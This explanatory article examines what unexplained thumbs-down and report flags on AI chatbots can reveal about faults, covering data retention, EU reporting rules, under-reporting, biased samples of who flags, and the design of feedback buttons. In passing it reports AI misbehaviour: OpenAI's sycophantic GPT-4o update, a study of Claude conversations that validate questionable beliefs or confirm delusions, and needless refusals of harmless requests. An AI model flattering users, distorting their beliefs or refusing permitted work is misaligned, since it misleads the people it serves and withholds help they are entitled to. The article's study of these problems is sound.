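# What unexplained user flags can and cannot reveal about problems in deployed AI models

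## What a flag is and what the provider receives

Most AI chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons under each answer, and many also have a "report" or "flag" button. A user who presses thumbs-down sends a complaint to the company that runs the model, usually without having to explain it. Companies collect these clicks in large numbers and treat them as evidence of how a model behaves after release, such as whether a new version is worse than the last or whether some users are getting dangerous advice. But a company can't tell from the click alone why the user was displeased.

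Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether antibiotics will help, then presses thumbs-down on the reply. The chatbot may have wrongly said yes, refused to discuss medicine, or given a good answer that took forty seconds to appear. It may have correctly said no to a user who was hoping for a prescription. Or the user may have pressed thumbs-down by accident while reaching for the copy button, which is beside the thumbs in some products. The provider receives the same click in every case, although an engineer would want to respond differently to nearly all of them and would probably do nothing about the last two.

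### Kinds of complaint

A *bare flag* is a thumbs-down, report or flag without a stated reason. An *explained report* is a complaint in which the user states what went wrong, in free text or by choosing a category. Providers also look at *implicit feedback*, which is what users do or write next without using a rating control, such as rephrasing the question, typing "that's not what I asked", or leaving. A typed objection can be more useful than a thumbs-down because the user says what went wrong, but the provider has to find it among millions of ordinary messages.

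A thumbs-down takes one tap and gives an overall verdict. Using a "report" button is closer to making an accusation that the content breaks a rule or a law, and it usually opens a form. In ChatGPT the two overlap. According to OpenAI's help page on reporting content, a user with a safety complaint should tap thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". A user who stops after the thumbs-down has left a bare flag, however serious the concern.

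Flagging content that other people have published requires more from the user. A reader can report someone else's shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in but must, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, describe the issue and identify the nature of the report. Mistral AI uses a multi-step form, and its *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* asks users to complete each section carefully. Forms like these all but guarantee that a report includes an explanation, but they take more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

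### What the record holds

The fullest record of a flag contains the time, the model version, a request identifier, and the conversation itself. Engineers can use the time to check whether a burst of complaints coincided with a software change, and the model version to separate complaints about different models. The request identifier lets staff look up what the servers logged about that exchange, such as how long the reply took. With the conversation, they can read what happened and run the request again to see whether the fault recurs.

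Products differ widely in how much of this they send. Kilo, a coding assistant, sends very little. According to its documentation page *Message Feedback*, a rating includes only the direction of the thumb, the provider and model that produced the response, and, if the response came through Kilo's own gateway, a request identifier that lets staff match the rating to the session. Users can withdraw a rating by clicking again. For responses that did not come through the gateway, Kilo can do little more than count thumbs for each model. Those counts are enough for one of Kilo's stated purposes, choosing better default models, but they help little with another, finding and fixing problems.

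In the antibiotics case, the provider could not tell any of the explanations apart from a Kilo-style record without a request identifier, unless the user noticed the slip and withdrew the click. With the identifier and good server logs, the provider could identify a slow reply. Anyone who read the conversation would recognize a refusal, but a reader would also need some medical knowledge to tell the false yes from the unwelcome no. Even the full text may not show whether the user resented a good answer or hit the flag while aiming for the copy button.

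Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is near the other end. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user on a consumer plan clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the entire related conversation, along with any custom styles or preferences, for up to five years. For commercial customers, Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?* adds model settings to the list. Anthropic also has a feedback channel that collects as little as Kilo's. Its coding tool, Claude Code, occasionally asks "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic's *Data usage* says that the company records only the rating. Claude Code may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the transcript.

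| Channel | What reaches the company | How long the conversation stays |
|---|---|---|
| Kilo, thumbs | Rating, provider and model; request identifier for gateway traffic | The rating includes no conversation |
| Claude Code, session survey (Anthropic) | Rating only | The rating includes no conversation |
| Claude Code, optional upload after the survey | Transcripts and the raw session log | Up to 6 months |
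| Claude Code, `/feedback` command | Full conversation history, including code | 5 years |
| Claude, thumbs (Anthropic) | Whole conversation, styles and preferences | Up to 5 years |

### What consent and retention rule out

Privacy rules shape these records as much as engineering does, and so limit which problems an analyst can diagnose later. Anthropic's stored conversations exclude raw content from connectors, which let Claude read a user's files in services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied that content into the chat. If a user flags a bad summary of a contract that Claude fetched from Drive, a reviewer may have the summary but not the contract. Anthropic also de-links the feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. An analyst will then struggle to tell whether ten flags came from ten people or one, and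 cannot link a flagged chat to a later one in which the same user found that the advice was wrong.

Retention matters most when a problem is discovered late. Anthropic's policy for Claude Code is to keep ordinary sessions for 30 days when consumers decline to have their data used for model improvement. If engineers begin to suspect in March that something went wrong in December, those sessions will be gone, but the ones that users sent in with the `/feedback` command will still be available.

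Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced the same constraint in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. To study current use, they drew on 1.5 million conversations from eight days in December 2025. Ordinary chats were not kept long enough to cover the preceding year, so for that period they sampled more than 500,000 interactions from the stored thumbs data. The share of worrying conversations rose over that year, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from changes in the conversations and how much from changes in who was giving ratings. They also note that a rating applies to the whole conversation, so a thumbs-down at the end of a long exchange may not be about the last answer.

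OpenAI lets people opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training, but if they then press thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For organisations that build on OpenAI's models, the thumbs-down button in the Playground, a web page for trying the models out, is off by default and an account owner has to enable it, according to an OpenAI help page. Accounts under a "Zero Data Retention" arrangement cannot opt in to data sharing at all. If a fault mainly affects such customers, OpenAI could have very few flagged conversations to read.

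### What providers use flags for

The least demanding use of flags is comparing two versions of a model. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current model or a candidate and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such tests on a small number of users before a launch, with measures including thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns (a form of implicit feedback). Unexplained flags work fairly well here because misclicks and bad moods should be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference in thumbs probably comes from the model. However, the model with fewer thumbs-down is not necessarily better, and the comparison does not show what to fix.

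Flags are harder to use for finding bugs, because somebody has to trace the complaint to a defect. Companies also watch feedback in the days after a release. When OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, staff spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, before they began to reverse the update. OpenAI does not separate bare flags from written complaints in its account, so the episode is weak evidence for what flags alone can reveal.

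When a provider is watching for safety problems, a single flag on a conversation about suicide may deserve human review even if the overall rate of complaints has not changed. For that, the provider needs the text or at least a category. Users who report content to Mistral AI give the company the right to look at both the input and the output, partly so that it can keep the service from generating such material again.

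The remaining use is training. A company can reward a model for answers like those that drew a thumbs-up and penalise it for answers like those that drew a thumbs-down, as OpenAI did in that same GPT-4o update. OpenAI reasonably writes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong," but the problem may have been a slow server, and training on the click would still penalise the model for the words of its answer.

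### A thin signal

Social media companies received unexplained flags long before chatbot providers did. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) called the flag "a thin form of communication" and examined how popular sites had built theirs. They described the simplest one they found, on the short-video service Vine, as a technical rendition of "I object." One click submitted a report immediately, and the user could not give a reason or withdraw the report.

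Other sites offered menus of reasons, but in their view a longer menu does not solve the problem, because the company still decides in advance which complaints users can make. No menu let a user mark something as troubling but worth keeping. In their opening case, several Facebook users gave graphic sexual content as their reason for flagging a still of two men kissing from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, though that described the picture badly. Facebook removed the image, then reinstated it and apologised after a public row.

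Crawford and Gillespie also argue that companies can benefit from how little information a flag contains. A site can cite flags as its community's wish when it removes a post, or explain them away when it keeps one, because nobody can prove what the flags meant. AI providers have a similar freedom. A product team that wants to launch can attribute a rise in thumbs-down ratings to users who dislike change, and flags without explanations contain nothing to contradict that.

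Flags on chatbot answers differ from flags on social media posts, mostly in ways that make the AI provider's position harder. A thousand people can flag the same video, and a moderator can learn from those flags taken together. A chatbot's answer normally has one reader and gets one flag at most, so the provider has to pool flags on different answers to different people and decide which of them reflect the same problem. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag social media posts, describes platforms that review the flagged item and, when warranted, remove it or ban the account. Deleting a chatbot's bad answer, by contrast, fixes very little, because the next person to ask may get the same one. The provider has to look for a fault in the model or the software around it, neither of which the user has seen.

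### Two rules on reporting channels

Some AI products must now offer a reporting channel. Google Play, the app store for Android phones, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users "report or flag offensive content to developers without needing to exit the app." Google's policy page, *AI-Generated Content*, adds that developers should use the reports to inform their filtering and moderation. As worded, the policy doesn't require users to give a reason, so a single button would seem to be enough.

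Article 16 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires much more. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it requires hosting services, which store material that users provide, to let anyone notify them of content they consider illegal. The article's second paragraph, quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires providers to make it easy to submit a notice with a "sufficiently substantiated explanation of the reasons", the exact electronic location of the content, and, with an exception for certain offences, the sender's name and email address. A bare flag includes none of these. Google's rule covers offensive content and the European one covers illegal content, so neither usually applies to an ordinary wrong answer, such as a mistaken reply about antibiotics.

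It is unsettled how far the Act extends into private chat. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings further duties. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the company already provides a form for illegal content "pursuant to Article 16". On that form, *Report Content*, OpenAI asks the sender to explain in detail why the content is illegal and to name the specific law where possible, and warns that it may not be able to act without enough information.

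The provider still has to check any reason a sender gives. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, every notice the company received under the Act in 2025 came with a category, but reviewers sometimes found a different violation from the one the sender had chosen, or none. Senders may hear little back. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used the form to report 20 ChatGPT answers about self-harm and eating disorders, each with a category. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply within two weeks, which did not identify the report it was answering. The test counted replies, so it doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI read the other 19 reports.

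## Why most problems draw no flag, and who flags the rest

Suppose the chatbot in the antibiotics example wrongly says that antibiotics will help with a cold. A flag reaches the company only if the user realises that the answer is wrong, thinks it worth reporting, and then finds the thumbs-down and presses it. Some users drop out at each step, so the chance that an answer is both faulty and flagged is a product of four probabilities:

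P(faulty and flagged) = P(fault) × P(user notices | fault) × P(thinks it worth reporting | notices) × P(finds and uses the control | thinks it worth reporting)

The vertical bar means "given". The product of the last three factors is the *response rate* for bad answers, the chance that a user rates an answer (here, with a flag) given that it was bad. A low value at a single step is enough to keep nearly all faults of some kind out of the record. In practice each step removes some kinds of fault more than others, so flags are a small and biased sample of what goes wrong.

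### What drops out at each step

People who ask whether antibiotics treat a cold generally don't know the answer, so a confident but false "yes" looks to them much like a correct reply. The same goes for invented sources, subtly biased advice and bugs in code that the user can't read. Users need no expertise to spot refusals, long delays and garbled formatting, and they notice nearly all of them.

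Even users who could catch an error often don't look for it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they correct chatbots. One said that out of five research papers a chatbot cites, "it makes up one or two", which they knew only because they had checked. Another called looking over the high-level structure of an answer "more of a gut check", and three others said something similar. Some pasted answers straight into their work when they were short of time.

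Omissions are even harder to notice. Users of a deployed AI reviewer of research papers could like or dislike each of its comments without giving a reason. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a language model to infer why users had disliked 283 comments. Apart from one unclear case, every inferred reason concerned something the reviewer had said, such as a false alarm, a nitpick or a correct point that the author didn't accept. Users couldn't dislike a comment that the reviewer failed to make. Yet in a separate test, the best version of the reviewer missed more than a quarter of the errors planted in papers. The paper concludes from the deployment that false alarms are the more pressing limitation, but dislikes could hardly have revealed missed errors.

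Other users notice a problem only after they have left the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out in their study of Claude conversations that someone may follow a chatbot's advice, regret it, and never return to the conversation to say so. A false answer about a medicine or a tax deadline may not cause trouble until weeks after the user has closed the chat.

Users who notice a fault mostly try to work around it. Half of the people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* said they rephrase or repeat the request, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Others start a new chat, switch to a different model or finish the task by hand. Faults that are easy to work around therefore tend to go unflagged, however common they are. A coding assistant that gets things right only on the second attempt could waste a lot of time and draw few complaints.

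A user also has little to gain from reporting. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 152 who had sent written comments through the interface, only 17 had heard anything back. Their leading motive was to contribute to AI development, and concern about social or ethical problems came last among the motives listed. People who press thumbs-down without commenting may have other motives. But if users see the feedback box mainly as a way to help improve performance, they may not think of using it when an answer is unfair to somebody.

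The last step is finding and using the feedback control. Of the 78 people in the survey who had never used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, 27 did not know the features existed and another seven were unsure how to use them. The interviews included five less experienced chatbot users, among them teachers and retired people. Four of the five had not realised they could give feedback, which in the interviews included typing a correction as well as pressing a button. This step filters out users more than particular faults, so it hides problems that mainly affect newcomers.

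Flagging also excludes everyone who is not a user. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that a person has to prompt ChatGPT before the interface offers any way to comment on it. If a chatbot drafts a letter that falsely accuses a neighbour, the neighbour can't flag it, and the user who sent the letter may be satisfied with it.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers in a week, inventing a citation in 20,000 of them and refusing a harmless request in 5,000. The percentages below are made up, and the two faults differ only in how easily users notice them.

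| | Invented citation | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| User notices | 10%, leaving 2,000 | 100%, leaving 5,000 |
| Thinks it worth reporting | 20%, leaving 400 | 20%, leaving 1,000 |
| Finds and uses the control | 50%, leaving 200 | 50%, leaving 500 |
| Response rate | 1% | 10% |

Not counting any flags on good answers, the company receives 700 flags, a rate of 0.07%. Refusals make up 71% of the flags but only 20% of the faults. An engineer who ranked problems by number of flags would start with refusals, although invented citations are four times as common and probably do more harm.

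More flags would not correct the ranking. If the company made the button so easy to find that every user who wanted to report a problem did, flags for refusals and for invented citations would both double, and refusals would still make up 71% of the total. If the company instead turned each citation into a link, and users then noticed 20% of the invented ones, flags for citations would rise from 200 to 400 and the total from 700 to 900. On a chart of complaints, the model would appear to have gotten worse that week, even though it had not changed and users were better protected.

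### How often users rate answers

Measured flag rates are low, and they vary with the product and with what the company counts. Over thirteen weeks, users of the AI paper reviewer voted on 2.5% of the comments they saw (690 of 27,587) and disliked 1.0%. They were about twice as likely to mark a comment as resolved (4.9%) as to vote on it, perhaps because ticking off a list helps the person doing it. Some seem to have used the resolve button to complain, too. Users marked 41% of the disliked comments as resolved, against 24% of the liked ones, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* suggests that people were dismissing comments they disagreed with.

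*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that developers at Google rated only 0.6% of an internal coding assistant's turns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a "love" reaction, a form of praise that requires the user to press and hold the message and then choose a heart.

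*ClinQueryAgent* (2026) reports the highest rate, from a small chatbot for querying health data that asked users "Was this useful?" and showed a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Users answered in 47 of 354 chats, or 13%. The prompt may explain much of why the rate is higher, but the 128 users were also testing an early version of a work tool and probably had more reason to help than the average person chatting on a phone. The rate is also counted per chat, and a chat with ten answers gives the user ten chances to rate something.

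These measured rates are a better guide to what a provider receives than surveys, in which users report rating far more often. In the survey of ChatGPT users, 76% said they had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, and over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. But Cooper and Zafiroglu set out to find people who had sent feedback, recruited some of them from forums for AI enthusiasts, and had no access to records of what respondents had done.

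None of these figures is strictly a response rate, because nobody knows how many of the unrated answers were bad. A 1% flag rate could mean that 1% of answers were bad and users flagged all of them, or that 20% were bad and users flagged one in twenty.

### The missing share in drug safety

Medicine has a similar problem and has gone further in measuring it. Doctors and patients can report suspected drug harms to a regulator, but *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

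To estimate how many problems go unreported, researchers need a second count that does not depend on anyone deciding to report. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, took theirs from a study that actively monitored patients using a glaucoma medicine or a brand of artificial tears. They estimated under-reporting from the gap between the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses in that study and the number of voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold.

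Even serious harm often goes unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. In other studies the paper cites, hospital staff had reported 47.5% of 80 cases of anaphylaxis and 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Some reports are lost at the last step of the chain, as they are with chatbots. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction.

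These differences make it risky to estimate total reactions by multiplying reports by a standard factor. If 94% of reactions go unreported, 100 reports imply about 1,700 reactions. The Canadian rate for toxic epidermal necrolysis would imply 2,500, and the rate for anaphylaxis about 210. AI providers would face the same difficulty. In the worked example, the company would have to multiply flags by 100 for invented citations and by 10 for refusals, but it could not tell from bare flags which were which.

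The comparison is imperfect for several reasons. Anaphylaxis has diagnostic criteria and usually leaves a hospital record whether or not anyone reports it, whereas a bad chatbot answer leaves nothing comparable. The nearest equivalent to active monitoring is a random audit by experts or automated systems, but the reviewer has to decide what counts as bad and may not know what the user needed. Drug reports also include an explanation, since they identify a medicine and a suspected reaction, and many come from clinicians trained to recognise the harm. Patients with a rash know they have it, but someone who has believed a false answer may not notice anything wrong. And a drug's formula usually stays the same for years, while companies change their models so often that an estimate of the share of problems that go unflagged could be out of date within months.

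### Who flags

The survey of ChatGPT users is the most detailed public evidence on who rates answers. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though the association was weak. Cooper and Zafiroglu found no significant association between rating answers and age, gender, region, training in AI or work in the field.

Written comments came from a narrower group than thumbs ratings. People who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have sent comments, and the share who had done so also varied by region. Neither factor made a significant difference to whether people gave thumbs ratings. If this holds more widely, a provider that reads only explained reports will hear disproportionately from people with technical experience, while unexplained flags, though vague, will come from a broader public.

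The survey supports few other conclusions. Its comparisons between groups used only whether people had ever rated an answer, so someone who had pressed the button once counted the same as someone who pressed it daily. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35 and only four were 65 or over, so we can infer almost nothing about older people from the lack of an association with age. Respondents named the languages they spoke, but the researchers did not test whether language affected rating, and those recruited through the platform Prolific had to be fluent in English. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether Zulu speakers, for example, would report a chatbot's poor Zulu to the company behind it.

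Rating also varies with the task. Han and colleagues observed that love reactions cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what they call AI bonding, and that people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Complaints may cluster in other tasks, such as debugging code, where users have more reason to be annoyed than to send a heart. Meta has not published a matching breakdown for its thumbs-down.

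Unhappy users may also stop flagging because they leave. Han and colleagues compared what people did on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. Each ten-percentage-point increase in a person's thumbs-down ratio was associated with 7% lower odds of staying. This is a correlation, and the researchers adjusted for only a few measures, such as the number of first-day prompts. Still, if a product drives away its harshest critics, its flag rate could fall without any change to the model.

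No provider appears to have published flag rates by users' language, age or knowledge of the subject. The lack of data on subject knowledge may be the most serious gap, because a doctor is more likely than a patient to notice a wrong answer about antibiotics. Some of the other breakdowns should be feasible, since OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) divides ChatGPT messages by self-reported age, country, subscription plan and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. It has no figures on who rates the answers.

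### When the users change and the model does not

If groups of users flag at different rates, the overall flag rate depends on the mix of users as well as on the model. Suppose that heavy users flag 2% of the answers they receive and casual users flag 0.2%. When heavy users receive 10% of all answers, the overall rate is

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.2% = 0.38%

If their share of answers grows to 20%, it becomes

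0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 0.2% = 0.56%

Complaints per answer have risen by nearly half, although the model has not changed. A new feature for programmers or a school holiday that keeps casual users away could cause such a rise. If the rise happened in the same week as a model update, people would probably blame the update.

A change of users can also hide a real decline in quality. If a new model is worse for everybody, heavy users might flag 2.4% of answers instead of 2%, and casual users 0.24% instead of 0.2%. If a free offer brings in many casual users in the same month, the heavy users' share of answers might fall from 20% back to 10%. The overall flag rate would then be 0.10 × 2.4% + 0.90 × 0.24%, or about 0.46%. That is almost a fifth lower than the starting rate of 0.56%, even though each group flags answers 20% more often.

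A company can compare similar users by tracking the flag rate within each group, but only for groups it records, such as subscription plans or countries. Account records don't show users' expertise, their mood, or how much they trust the chatbot. An A/B test balances these hidden differences too, but it can only compare models that are running at the same time.

### A year of rated Claude conversations

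Sharma, McCain and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a trend in how Claude affects its users. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

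A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They used Claude models to grade each conversation on a scale from none to severe. For distorting reality, validating a questionable belief would count as moderate and confirming a delusion as severe. They also graded circumstances that might make such harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the chatbot. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level.

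The trend analysis used 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 42,857 from each month except the last, which had only partial data and contributed 6,475. Equal samples keep busy months from dominating the results, but they also hide whether the number of ratings rose or fell over the year. The thumbs ratings came with no stated reason and served only to select conversations for the sample. The evidence of problems came from the models' reading of the text.

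Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10% of rated interactions. Vulnerability rose more than any other aggravating circumstance, with moderate cases reaching about 4% by November. Signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, increased in the summer of 2025 and then partly declined.

A change in topics may explain part of the increase in disempowerment potential. Software development, where disempowerment is rare, made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, while the six riskiest topics, which include mental health and personal relationships, all grew. That shift alone would raise the overall figure, just as a larger share of heavy users raises the flag rate. But disempowerment potential also rose among conversations in the six riskiest topics, so the shift in topics can't account for all of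 the increase.

Comparing within topics does not rule out other changes among users. The people who rated conversations about relationships in late 2025 may have been more distressed than those who did so a year earlier. Or they may have been much the same people, now more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Either change would look like rising vulnerability in the transcripts. The researchers also considered whether users' lives had become harder, but thought this unlikely to produce such a clear trend.

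Better models could also have raised the figure by giving people less to complain about. Suppose that, of 1,000 rated conversations, 30 are worrying and 400 are complaints about code that didn't run. If the model improves and those 400 complaints disappear, the same 30 conversations make up 5% of the ratings instead of 3%. Sharma, McCain and colleagues raise this possibility, which is consistent with the falling share of software conversations and with a rise in the approval rate (thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs) from about 76% to 84%. But it can explain the increase within the riskiest topics only if routine complaints also declined there.

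The model may still be partly responsible. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas the effect of a change in the model's behaviour alone should have appeared at once. A release can also attract different users, change which users give ratings, and encourage people to confide more, so even a sudden jump would not have shown how much the model contributed. The researchers think the trend probably had several causes.

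Following the same people over time would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study examined each conversation separately. A series of random samples would at least have removed the question of who chose to rate, but the researchers had only one, from December 2025, with no earlier sample to compare it with.

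## How the design of the feedback control changes the signal

A company can change its flag rate by redesigning the feedback button, even if the model and its users stay the same. The button's position and wording affect how many people complain and what kinds of complaint they use it for.

No AI provider appears to have published a randomised experiment on a chatbot's rating buttons. The closest evidence is *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, working with eBay, inspected 40 products with AI features, eight of which had no feedback control. They then asked 24 eBay employees to assess some of the controls and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype in shopping scenarios. They recorded what people noticed and misunderstood, but did not measure how many flags each design would attract.

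Most of the measured effects come from Netflix and YouTube, where people rate videos partly to influence what they will be recommended next. Chatbot users rarely get such a direct benefit from giving feedback, so they may respond differently to a redesign of the feedback control.

### Finding and pressing the button

Frik and colleagues found that controls were harder to discover when users had to hover over an answer, press and hold it, or open a menu. Every participant noticed thumbs below the AI's output, but some missed thumbs superimposed on an image. Making the control more visible should bring in more flags, but the average flag should be less serious, since someone who searches a menu to complain is probably angrier than someone who taps a visible icon. Accidental clicks may also increase in designs like the one proposed for an AI assistant in GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*,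 where the thumbs share a bar with the copy button and have the same visual style.

Serious complaints may not follow this pattern. In the eBay tests, some participants who had to report something they considered harmful ignored the visible thumbs, which they took for a voting mechanism, and searched the menus for a "report" option or customer support. A company that removed a rarely used "report" option might see little change in its total feedback but lose some of the complaints it most needs.

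Extra steps reduce the number of complaints. According to Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, part of Amazon's guidance for designers, too many follow-up questions can make users abandon the process midway. How many complaints the company misses depends on when the software sends the rating. Suppose 1,000 people press thumbs-down, which opens a form that 400 fill in and 600 close. If the first click sends the rating, the company receives 400 flags with explanations and 600 without. If users must also press "submit", it receives only the 400 with explanations. Frik and colleagues found both arrangements in existing products.

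A follow-up form can also change the balance between praise and complaint. Under Cloudscape's guidelines, the form opens only after a thumbs-down. Users who learn this may stop reporting small problems, which would raise the approval rate even though the answers were no better.

Letting users withdraw a flag should remove some accidental flags and some made in anger, if people know they can do it. The eBay prototype showed an "Unsend" link for six seconds, and many participants overlooked it until the researchers pointed it out. Kilo's users withdraw a rating by clicking the thumb a second time, which isn't obvious either. When the researchers asked what it would mean if a filled thumb became empty again, some participants said they would assume a glitch.

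### One answer or the whole conversation

The flag rate also depends on whether the company counts turns or conversations. The Google developers studied by Nam and colleagues rated about 200 of their coding assistant's turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, or 2% of all conversations. The rate is therefore more than three times as high per conversation as per turn, and a chart that switched from turns to conversations partway through would show an increase even if users flagged no more often than before.

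If a company replaced the thumbs under each answer with one rating at the end of each conversation, those 120 conversations could produce at most 120 ratings. Each rating would also be harder to interpret, because a user who received five good answers and one bad one would have to rate all six together.

Users don't always treat a thumb under an answer as a rating of that specific answer. Even when a feature produced a single item, participants in the eBay tests disagreed about whether they were rating that item or the feature as a whole. Their interpretations varied more when a response combined text with product listings. The company's records may lose further detail. GitLab's proposal puts thumbs on each response but describes adding two fields, the type of feedback and its time, to the record of each chat. If that is all the record contains, an analyst may struggle to tell which response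 the user disliked.

### Stars, thumbs and labels

In 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down. In a test on hundreds of thousands of users the year before, thumbs had produced three times as many ratings as stars (Samuelson, 2017, *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*).

The new ratings also meant something different. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that stars had confused many members, who knew them from shopping and review sites where each rating feeds into a public average. Members understood thumbs as a way to teach the system their tastes. A high star rating could mean that a film was good, whether or not the person wanted to see more like it. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) reports that Netflix's head of product said people's ratings differed greatly from what they watched.

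A chatbot provider may not see ratings triple as Netflix did. Besides changing the number of options, Netflix gave people a reason to press thumbs-down, because doing so told the service to stop suggesting the title. The 200% increase includes both praise and complaints, so complaints alone may have grown by more or less. Like most thumbs ratings on chatbots, these came without a stated reason.

Thumbs ratings also lose information about severity. Someone who would have given a chatbot's answer three stars has to choose thumbs-up or thumbs-down or say nothing, and a dull answer gets the same thumbs-down as a dangerous one. But participants in the eBay tests were unsure what a five-star rating covered and found the scale needlessly fine-grained. One complained of "too many shades of gray". If people don't know what separates two stars from three, the extra detail is mostly noise.

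The wording of a feedback control's label can affect which problems users flag. A bold text label made the control more noticeable to participants, which should increase the number of flags. But Frik and colleagues warn that labels such as "Helpful" and "Not helpful" may lead users to think about usefulness and overlook problems such as bias. A user may well find it helpful to be told, wrongly, that antibiotics will cure a cold, while one hoping for a prescription may find the correct answer unhelpful. A "report" label probably attracts fewer and more serious complaints because it suggests that a rule has been broken. Adding a flag icon next to the thumbs confused some participants, who couldn't tell how it differed from thumbs-down.

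### Prompts, public counts and what happens next

Asking users for a rating usually brings in more ratings, as the health-data chatbot's "Was this useful?" probably did. It also reaches people who would never have volunteered an opinion, so the ratings should be closer to those of an average user. If the software asks at random and counts how often it asks, the company at least knows how many people declined. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code set the probability that its session survey appears, so the number of ratings depends partly on their settings.

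A feedback prompt that appears after a particular event gives a different sample. In May 2023, ChatGPT users who had regenerated an answer saw a prompt to rate the new one as better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that 63% of their respondents had answered this prompt, compared with 29% who had sent written comments. People often regenerate an answer because the first one disappointed them, so these ratings would make the model's answers in general look worse than they are. They are better suited to judging whether a second attempt helps.

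Public counts give people another reason to press the button. In 2021 YouTube ran an experiment in which viewers could still dislike a video but could not see its dislike count. YouTube found fewer "dislike attacks", in which people try to drive up a video's count, and confirmed that such attacks affected smaller channels disproportionately. YouTube's creator liaison, quoted by Social Media Today, compared the visible count to "a game with a visible scoreboard". The company then hid the counts across the site, though creators could still see their own.

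Hiding YouTube's public dislike count reduced one kind of dislike and probably left the rest closer to viewers' own opinions of the video. YouTube gave no figures for the drop. The result matters little for ordinary chatbot answers, which have no public count, but people who organise elsewhere can still coordinate their flags.

Users may also stop flagging if they think nothing will come of it. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* examined whether YouTube's feedback tools affect what people see next. It used data from 22,722 volunteers, covering nearly 568 million videos according to Fortune (2022), and a survey of 2,757 participants. People felt that the tools did not change their recommendations at all. The measured effect was small. Most unwanted videos still got through, and the tools cut them by almost half at best, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't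 doing what you want*. A YouTube spokesperson, quoted in Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, objected that Mozilla had failed to "take into account how our systems actually work".

Mozilla measured how the buttons affect recommendations, so its findings are only indirect evidence that disappointed users press them less. Some of the eBay users doubted that product teams would read their feedback or fix the problem. Several saw a thank-you message as a sign that the company would take them seriously. Such messages may encourage people to flag again, but they can appear whether or not anyone reads the complaint.

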